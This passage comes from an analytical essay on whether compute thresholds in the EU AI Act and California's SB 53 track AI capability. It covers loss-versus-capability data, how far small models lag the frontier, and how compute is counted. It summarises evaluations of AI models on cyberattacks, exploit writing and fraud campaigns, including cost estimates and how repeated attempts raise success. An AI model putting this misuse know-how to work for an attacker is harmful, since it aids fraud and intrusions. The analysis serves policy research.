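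How much it matters for a compute threshold that small models keep up with the largest ones depends on the harm. If an attack requires a fixed level of skill, a small model that reaches that level poses a risk even if the largest models have since moved further ahead. If the danger comes from abilities that defenders don't yet have, the remaining gap between small and large models still matters.

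## Trends across models that have been released

The experiments behind the scaling formulas used models far below any legal threshold. Commercial models are large enough to reach those thresholds, and well over a hundred have come out since 2023, but nobody designed them as an experiment. A model from 2026 differs from one from 2024 in its data, architecture, tuning and length of reasoning, and its developer usually discloses little about any of these.

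Until recently, developers of the leading closed models also kept their pretraining loss secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both discussed whether developers should agree on limits based on loss. Their data also make it possible to roughly separate what pretraining contributed to recent models from what came afterwards.

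### Measuring loss and ability

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation behind OpenAI's chart. For each token in a test text, the researchers look up the probability p that the base model gave to it. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

GPT-4o's base model has a loss (log-perplexity) of 0.904, which corresponds to giving the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to about 42%.

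OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Anthropic's figures are on a different scale and fall from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased one. Readers can't compare the two companies' numbers because a model's score depends on the test data and on how the model divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

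For ability, the usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)* (2025) combines over 42 benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory. It works much like Arena's formula, with tests in place of opponents. In a simple version, a model with ability C has this chance of solving a problem from a benchmark with difficulty D:

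$$P(\text{solved}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big)$$

Here α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting all the results together puts every model and benchmark on one scale, even though no model has been tested on all the benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

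The scale's units are arbitrary, as they are for IQ, so ten points at the bottom may not represent the same amount of ability as ten at the top. Anthropic's own version adds internal tests and gives different numbers for recent models. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on that version.

### Models with the same loss

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists the values in Kaplan's charts. The index scores are from Anthropic's version.

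| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 is barely better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but it scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is better than o3 at predicting text but scores 12 points lower.

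When Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, it couldn't be sure that OpenAI had built both on the same base model. Equal loss doesn't prove that it did, but it does mean that o1's base was no better at predicting OpenAI's code. A much stronger base is therefore an unlikely explanation for o1's lead.

The same three Sonnet models also improve on the public index, where Epoch AI scores them at 130.0, 134.3 and 141.8, so the trend doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Most of the improvement came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI tested with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

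Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the public index. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

That conclusion is less secure than the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The held-out sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubts. Two base models with equal loss on a set of code might also differ in other areas, such as how much chemistry they know.

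Pretraining progress sped up again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the capability index had not accelerated as much. A fall of 0.01 in loss therefore doesn't always raise the index by the same number of points.

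Anthropic's figures for its latest models show the same loose connection between loss and score. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse loss, 0.243, but scored higher, at 177.4. Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. The internal model may have scored lower because it had less post-training than the two finished products.

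Comparisons between the companies need more caution because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the setup available to the public.

### A regression on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight base model and measure its loss directly. In November 2026, Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The sample includes every reasoning model with a published index score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine used.

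Ivanov measured each base model on nine datasets of code, web text and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. The next step was to fit a linear formula:

$$\text{index score} = a - b\,L + c\,t$$

L is the base model's loss, and t is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient b measures the effect of better prediction on the score, and c is how much the score rises each year among models whose base models have the same loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

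The estimate for c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two open-weight models have base models with the same loss, and one was released a year after the other, the formula predicts that the newer one will score about 7 points higher.

For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for tracking record scores to open-weight reasoning models and got 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material. This partly answers a criticism of OpenAI's chart that newer models may look better on code because developers now train them on more of it.

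The coefficient c covers every improvement over time that doesn't show up in the loss. That includes preference tuning, distillation on a stronger model's answers, reasoning training, and longer answers when people use the model. It also includes any improvement in the pretraining data that makes a base model easier to teach without making it better at predicting the test text. So the regression can't establish that post-training produced 52% of the progress and pretraining the other 48%.

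The percentage also compares two different kinds of trend. All 19 models determine the 6.9, while only the record-setters determine the 13.3.

A linear formula also adds the same number of points for a year of better post-training whether the base model is weak or strong. In several experiments with preference tuning and reasoning, larger models gained more. If that holds here, 6.9 is an average that may fit neither the smallest nor the largest models well.

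Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time jump from teaching a model to reason. Epoch AI's scores give an idea of its size. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Of the two July 2025 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the ordinary one scores 139.0 and the one that reasons at length scores 144.8. Each difference equals nearly a year of the improvement that Ivanov measured.

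Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Limiting the sample to one developer could change the estimate considerably, although 52% always stayed within the error range.

### Fixed loss and fixed compute

A compute threshold fixes the number of operations, while Ivanov's regression holds the loss constant. The difference matters because developers keep finding ways to reach a given loss with less computation. Suppose better data and methods lower the loss that a fixed pretraining budget can reach by g a year. On Ivanov's formula, the score at that budget then rises each year by

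$$c + b\,g$$

The 6.9 points a year exclude gains from better pretraining methods, so if those methods improve at all, models trained just below a compute threshold improve by more than that each year.

However, some of the improvement in c comes from using more compute for reasoning training, which a law that counts all training compute would include. Neither Ivanov nor the two companies published the totals needed to correct for this. Raschka's only complaint about OpenAI's chart is that it shows loss by date rather than by training FLOP.

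### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to 机器之心. Many had used considerably less, he wrote, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier. California and New York both set their legal thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

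Kaplan attributes this to algorithms, which have improved so quickly that total training compute is a much weaker guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

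Kaplan and McCandlish are the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper, which supplied much of the original evidence for counting compute. The paper is compatible with McCandlish's statement because it described what happens when developers use more compute with the same methods, while the statement is about a period in which the methods changed. In the policy debate, Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold since June 2026.

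McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. "Most" leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. He also left much of the accounting unclear. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training. That still leaves at least three open points:

- **Training data from other models.** Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all learned partly from synthetic data that other models had generated. McCandlish's statement doesn't settle whether the compute for generating it counts, or for training the models that did so.
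- **Inherited training.** A developer can continue pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new name. The total for the new model depends on whether it includes the old model's training.
- **Number format.** Chips can do arithmetic with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the 8-bit kind is faster. A count of operations treats the two alike, though a developer can do more of the 8-bit kind in the same time on the same chips.

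Vladimir Nesov, who writes forum posts estimating the size of frontier models, argued in reply to backslashN that McCandlish's wording is consistent with the strongest models having exceeded 10^26. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The models Nesov places below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.

Nesov works backwards from what it probably costs Anthropic to run a model, which gives a rough idea of its size. The disclosure forced a revision. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token, with 120 training tokens per parameter, and now suggests 450 billion and 60. With the 6ND formula, those assumptions give:

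- Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- After: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov chose the new figure to agree with McCandlish, so the agreement is not independent evidence for it. The episode does show how uncertain outside estimates are, since a careful observer's figure for a well-known family of models fell by a factor of four after a single post.

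Nesov's reasoning also limits what we can conclude from the disclosure. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. On these numbers, the compute needed to match Fable 5 has fallen only to about the threshold.

### How far small models trail the best ones

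Epoch AI's dated scores also show how long small models take to match the leading ones. For each of seven small open-weight models, the table shows the time between its release and that of the first model of any size to score at least as high. The last column shows the gap in score between the small model and the best model available when it came out.

| Small model | Released | Score | First to score as high | Lag in months | Points behind the best |
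|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 111.8 | GPT-4 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 116.3 | GPT-4 | 13 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1-mini | 6 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1 | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3 | 12 | 14 |

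These models are small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run. At four bits per parameter, Gemma 4 31B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card.

Small models lag the leaders by 6 to 15 months, and neither this lag nor the gap in points shows a clear trend. Both groups improved by about 33 points in two and a half years. One would expect this pattern if small models continue to benefit from advances at the frontier without catching up.

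The individual lags are rough. gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.2 points higher than o1-mini, and treating the two as equal would make its lag 11 months instead of 8. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for gpt-oss-20b runs from 127.5 to 139.4, which covers most of a year's progress. The lags also come from a selection of seven models, not from a fitted trend.

A model at a constant distance from the frontier still passes any fixed level of ability sooner or later. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. By the 6ND estimate, Alibaba would have had to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It scores 7 points higher than GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model fourteen months earlier. (GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so part of the lead comes from that.)

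Comparing only non-reasoning models gives a similar result. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores 129.0. Gemma 3 27B, released eight months later with a fifteenth of the parameters, scores 130.8, which is equal within the margin of error. A model with 405 billion parameters crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 4 trillion training tokens, while one with 27 billion needs about 62 trillion.

### Which improvement was responsible

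Released models can show how much the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen, but not how much each improvement contributed. Suppose it falls by a factor of 12 in two years. Better data might account for a factor of 3, a better architecture for 2, reasoning training for 2 and preference tuning for nothing. The same 12-fold drop would result if data accounted for 1.5, architecture for nothing, reasoning training for 4 and preference tuning for 2. Adding more models to the sample doesn't help much, because developers adopt all of these improvements at around the same time.

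Some apparent gains in efficiency come from extra training compute. Llama 2 7B scored 98.4 in July 2023, and Llama 3 8B scored 116.3 nine months later. The two models are almost the same size, but Meta trained the newer one on about 15 trillion tokens and the older one on about 2 trillion, so the newer one used between eight and nine times as much training compute. A rule based on training compute would account for that increase, unlike a rule based on size.

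The timing of improvements is another possible clue. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. But the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026, and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate that year but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI's scores, in which Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from February 2024 to August 2025 and by about 21 points a year from then until June 2026.

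Many people attribute the acceleration of 2025 to AI agents that help write the code for new models. Nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when agents weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, may have caused both, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gains can be divided between pretraining and other methods. Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, reasoning training could account for the whole difference between GPT-4o and o3 and still be useless without a good base model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it unclear to what extent further post-training progress depends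 on better base models. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The released models can't be used to settle this, because developers have kept improving both base models and post-training.

Preference tuning is the least supported explanation for the gains. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4o on human preferences before it released o1 and o3, and DeepSeek had done the same with DeepSeek-V3 before R1. Adding preference tuning therefore can't explain the gains in those pairs, although doing it better might have contributed a little. In Ivanov's regression, it is one of several factors combined in the 6.9 points, and McCandlish doesn't mention it in the statement. A falling compute requirement is a good reason to doubt a fixed threshold, but it isn't evidence that preference tuning made small models as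 capable as large ones.

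## Whether hazardous capabilities carry over to small models

Compute thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists catastrophic outcomes that include an AI breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish and an AI helping people with little or moderate skill make biological weapons. A small model that writes well or solves competition mathematics problems weakens the case for a threshold only if it can also do things like these.

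The evidence on small models is very different for harms that need only modest ability repeated many times, harms that need expert knowledge, and harms that need long stretches of work without human help.

Most published tests compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than small models with large ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*), so its results can't show what a model a hundredth of that size can do.

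### Modest ability, repeated many times

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much computing power four kinds of campaign would need if they used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at RAND, based the size of most campaigns on a past case.

| Campaign | Scale | Models measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees | Phi-2, Mistral 7B |
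| Political posts from automated accounts | About 65,000 posts in two weeks | Phi-2, Mistral 7B |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Live conversation, with replies in 1–2 seconds | The same two, plus two speech models |
| Fake nude images for extortion | About 100,000 images | Stable Diffusion XL |

A single older data-center processor or a high-end Apple computer would be enough for most of the estimates. Ten of those processors, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest.

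The political posts show why. At the top of Puri's range, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes

$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^7 = 6 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H100 processor at its peak speed would finish in ten minutes.

Puri also measured ordinary workloads, such as predicting protein structures and training a recommendation system, and concluded that a limit low enough to stop these campaigns would disrupt a lot of legitimate business and research. That conclusion is about access to computing power for running models, but legal thresholds apply to training.

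The simulation shows that the campaigns are cheap to run, but Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to make them work. The best evidence that they are comes from experiments on people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whom Puri cites, found that political messages from models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as persuasive as those from many larger models. In another study, people recognized synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, even though it came from lightweight models, some with fewer than 10 million parameters. Voice and image generators were already small, so they didn't need tuning or distillation to catch up with larger models.

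The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 could write them as persuasively as human experts, and Puri adds that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since passed Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena. Puri is using a preference ranking as a measure of ability. This is easier to defend for persuasion than for chemistry, but Arena's voters were judging answers they had requested, which is different from being deceived by an unsolicited email.

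Reports of real attacks support the same conclusion. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are programs, originally made for testing defenses, that let an AI model carry out an attack.

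The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but noisy and so easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

The statement doesn't give the size of the open models, and attackers who buy from illegal resellers may be using the largest closed models. Puri also notes that incident reports rarely identify the model. So there is strong evidence that small models can produce persuasive material at very low cost, but much weaker evidence of how often criminals choose them.

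### Expert knowledge

Small models store fewer facts than large ones, but this offers limited protection even against harms that depend on years of specialist training, where small models might be expected to lag most. This is because one specialty takes up little of a model's capacity and is easier to copy than broad knowledge.

The public evidence on biology is limited. Before releasing Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, Meta tested the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments. It performed at or below the level of three open-weight models with more parameters. Meta did not include a leading closed model in the comparison.

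Such tests also cover only part of what a harmful project would require. Meta's tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

*BioStudyBench* (2026) directly compares a small model with leading ones, though on harmless biomedical research. The models answered 25 questions from recent studies, first from memory and then with access to data and tools.

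| Model | From memory | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 75% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 27% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open-weight) | 24% | 56% |

Qwen3.8 27B, the small model, matched GPT-6 Luna when both answered from memory but scored 19 points lower when both had the data. Missing facts alone can't explain that gap, so the small model was probably also worse at the analysis. With only 25 questions, the 19-point gap could be partly due to chance, but the 39-point gap between Qwen and GPT-6 Astra is too large for chance to explain.

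There are more tests in cybersecurity. Meta gave each model multiple-choice questions, 40 problems from past hacking competitions and 12 tasks that required a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A model passed a problem or task if any of ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Questions | Competition problems | Exploit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 64% | 10 of 40 | 1 of 12 |
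| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 11 of 40 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 69% | 10 of 40 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71% | 7 of 40 | 1 of 12 |

Code World Model matched larger models, but they were all weak at the harder tasks. Qwen3-Coder uses only about 35 billion of its parameters for each token, and gpt-oss-120b about 5 billion, so Code World Model may have taken as much computation to train as some of the models it matched.

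In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reports that eight out of eight other models detected one of the most prominent of these flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

However, according to the technology outlet The Decoder, AISLE's founder had given the models the relevant pieces of code. Finding the flaw in a complete program is much harder. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The real flaw is hidden among about 500 false alarms. AISLE also sells a system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model.

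Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used a stricter standard, reviewing evidence on real software and counting a level of autonomy as reached only if most of a system's results held up. By October 2025, AI agents could find flaws, prove that they were real and repair them without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models reached comparable autonomy at finding flaws and proving them real. Lbath and colleagues also found that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably.

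In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag between open-weight and closed models on 70 of AISI's own short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on these tests, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 kept up at every level of difficulty, but only eight tasks were at the expert level.

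The gap is larger for writing exploits against the most heavily defended software. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading US models became able to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3, despite its size, did so in none.

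The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so public answers from its models would contain few examples of attack skills for a student model to learn from. If that is right, distillation can pass on general ability without passing on some hazardous abilities. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it wouldn't apply to a developer that distills its own unfiltered model.

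The evidence on expert-level harm from small models is weak in cybersecurity and almost nonexistent in biology. AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields.

### Long attacks without human help

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

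In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, did so about three months later, in July, but in only one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The three-month gap therefore understates how far behind the best open-weight model was.

Repetition can partly make up for unreliability. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time, and an attacker can tell when a break-in has worked. Cheap models make repetition affordable. AISI puts the cost of a long run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2, and extra attempts don't help if a model never gets past a particular step. Extra attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack.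 The Last Ones doesn't measure this effect because nobody is defending its network.

By December, frontier models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. AISI has not yet published results on this network for other companies' models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different measure, Epoch AI's cyber index, and reports a lag of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3. A delay of that length is substantial when one generation of models can solve a network that the previous one couldn't.

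None of these open-weight models is small. The most direct evidence on a small model comes from Meta, which tested whether Code World Model could break into ten practice machines. The testers gave it detailed information about each target, and when it failed a step, they supplied the answer and let it continue. Neither Code World Model nor the three models with more parameters compromised any of the machines, so the final result can't be used to rank them. Code World Model completed 41% of the steps on average, about the same as gpt-oss-120b at 42% but fewer than the other two at 54%.

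Meta limited each attempt to 15 minutes and gave the models only basic tools, so the test is hardly comparable to a 20-hour attack. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether small models can do long autonomous work, and the little there is doesn't suggest that they can. The lag of larger open-weight models still matters because AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before others can use the same abilities without a developer's safeguards.

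### Decisions about people's rights

Some serious harms don't require a capable model. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It analyzed characteristics such as dual nationality and income, and systematically discriminated against minorities and low-income families. The agency wrongly pursued people for debts, and the consequences included family separations and suicides.

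In van der Geest's hypothetical example, a small language model could do similar damage if a government used it to screen asylum applications. The danger comes from the authority officials give to the model's output and from nobody checking it. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, so the risk could even fall as training compute rises.

van der Geest, who works for the human rights organization ARTICLE 19, concludes that regulators should look at how a system is used and whom it affects, with compute as one input among many. The Dutch case is strong evidence that a compute threshold can't serve as a general test of whether an AI system is harmful. But it would be just as strong if nobody had ever tuned or distilled a small model, because the algorithm did its damage without matching a large model at anything.

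## What the laws count and how a distilled model fares under them

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk uses that apply regardless of how much compute went into the model. They would cover a system for screening asylum applications, like the one van der Geest imagined. These rules apply from December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Compute thresholds apply to general-purpose models before anyone knows how people will use them. Whether a threshold covers a distilled model depends on whether the compute total includes only the student's tuning, or also the training of its base model and its teacher.

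### The European presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials have no agreed way to measure these capabilities, so under Article 51 of the Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

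The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, applies the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, but must supply the evidence. It can't argue that safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission sees them as a way to manage a systemic risk rather than proof that there is none.

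The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the training compute. The Commission says on its help pages that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. A small model unusually good at agent tasks could therefore be subject to the full set of duties.

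This power is harder to use on small models because the Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise with the frontier and does not tie it to a fixed level of ability. A small model that trails the best ones by 6 to 15 months, like those in Epoch AI's data, could become able to help with a particular attack and still not count as one of the most advanced. The Commission would then have to base a designation on the model's impact, such as its reach in the European market.

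The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but none of the changes Mayer Brown lists, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, affects the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that in April it had not committed to doing so. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force in September. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules.

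### What goes into the European total

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and they explain which compute to count in far more detail than any American text does.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, the provider counts only operations that directly update the parameters. The Commission chose the number because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. One unnamed model on its list has only 600 million parameters but passes the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose,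 even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does just one thing.

The Act already covers many small tuned models, but the duties at this level have little to do with severe harm. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source license can skip most of the documentation.

For the 10^25 line, the Commission uses a broader total.

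| Provider must count | Provider may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any existing model whose parameters the new one starts from | Training reward models |
| | Evaluations, and research that only taught the staff something |

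If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute used to write all 100 counts toward the training total. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Estimates of the total may be off by up to 30%.

A provider that distills a model therefore counts the computation for running the teacher but not for training it. In the small example based on Busbridge and colleagues' formula, leaving out the teacher's training would remove about 94% of the total 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

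Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission made the rule proportional because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

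A third of the original model's training compute is a very high threshold for tuning. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning has quickly changed what an open-weight model could do with far less compute. In an extreme case, the mathematics score of Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 nearly doubled after tuning that used less than a forty-thousandth of the compute the rule would require.

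### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. The statute, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so reasoning training counts in full and a developer can cross the threshold after pretraining has ended.

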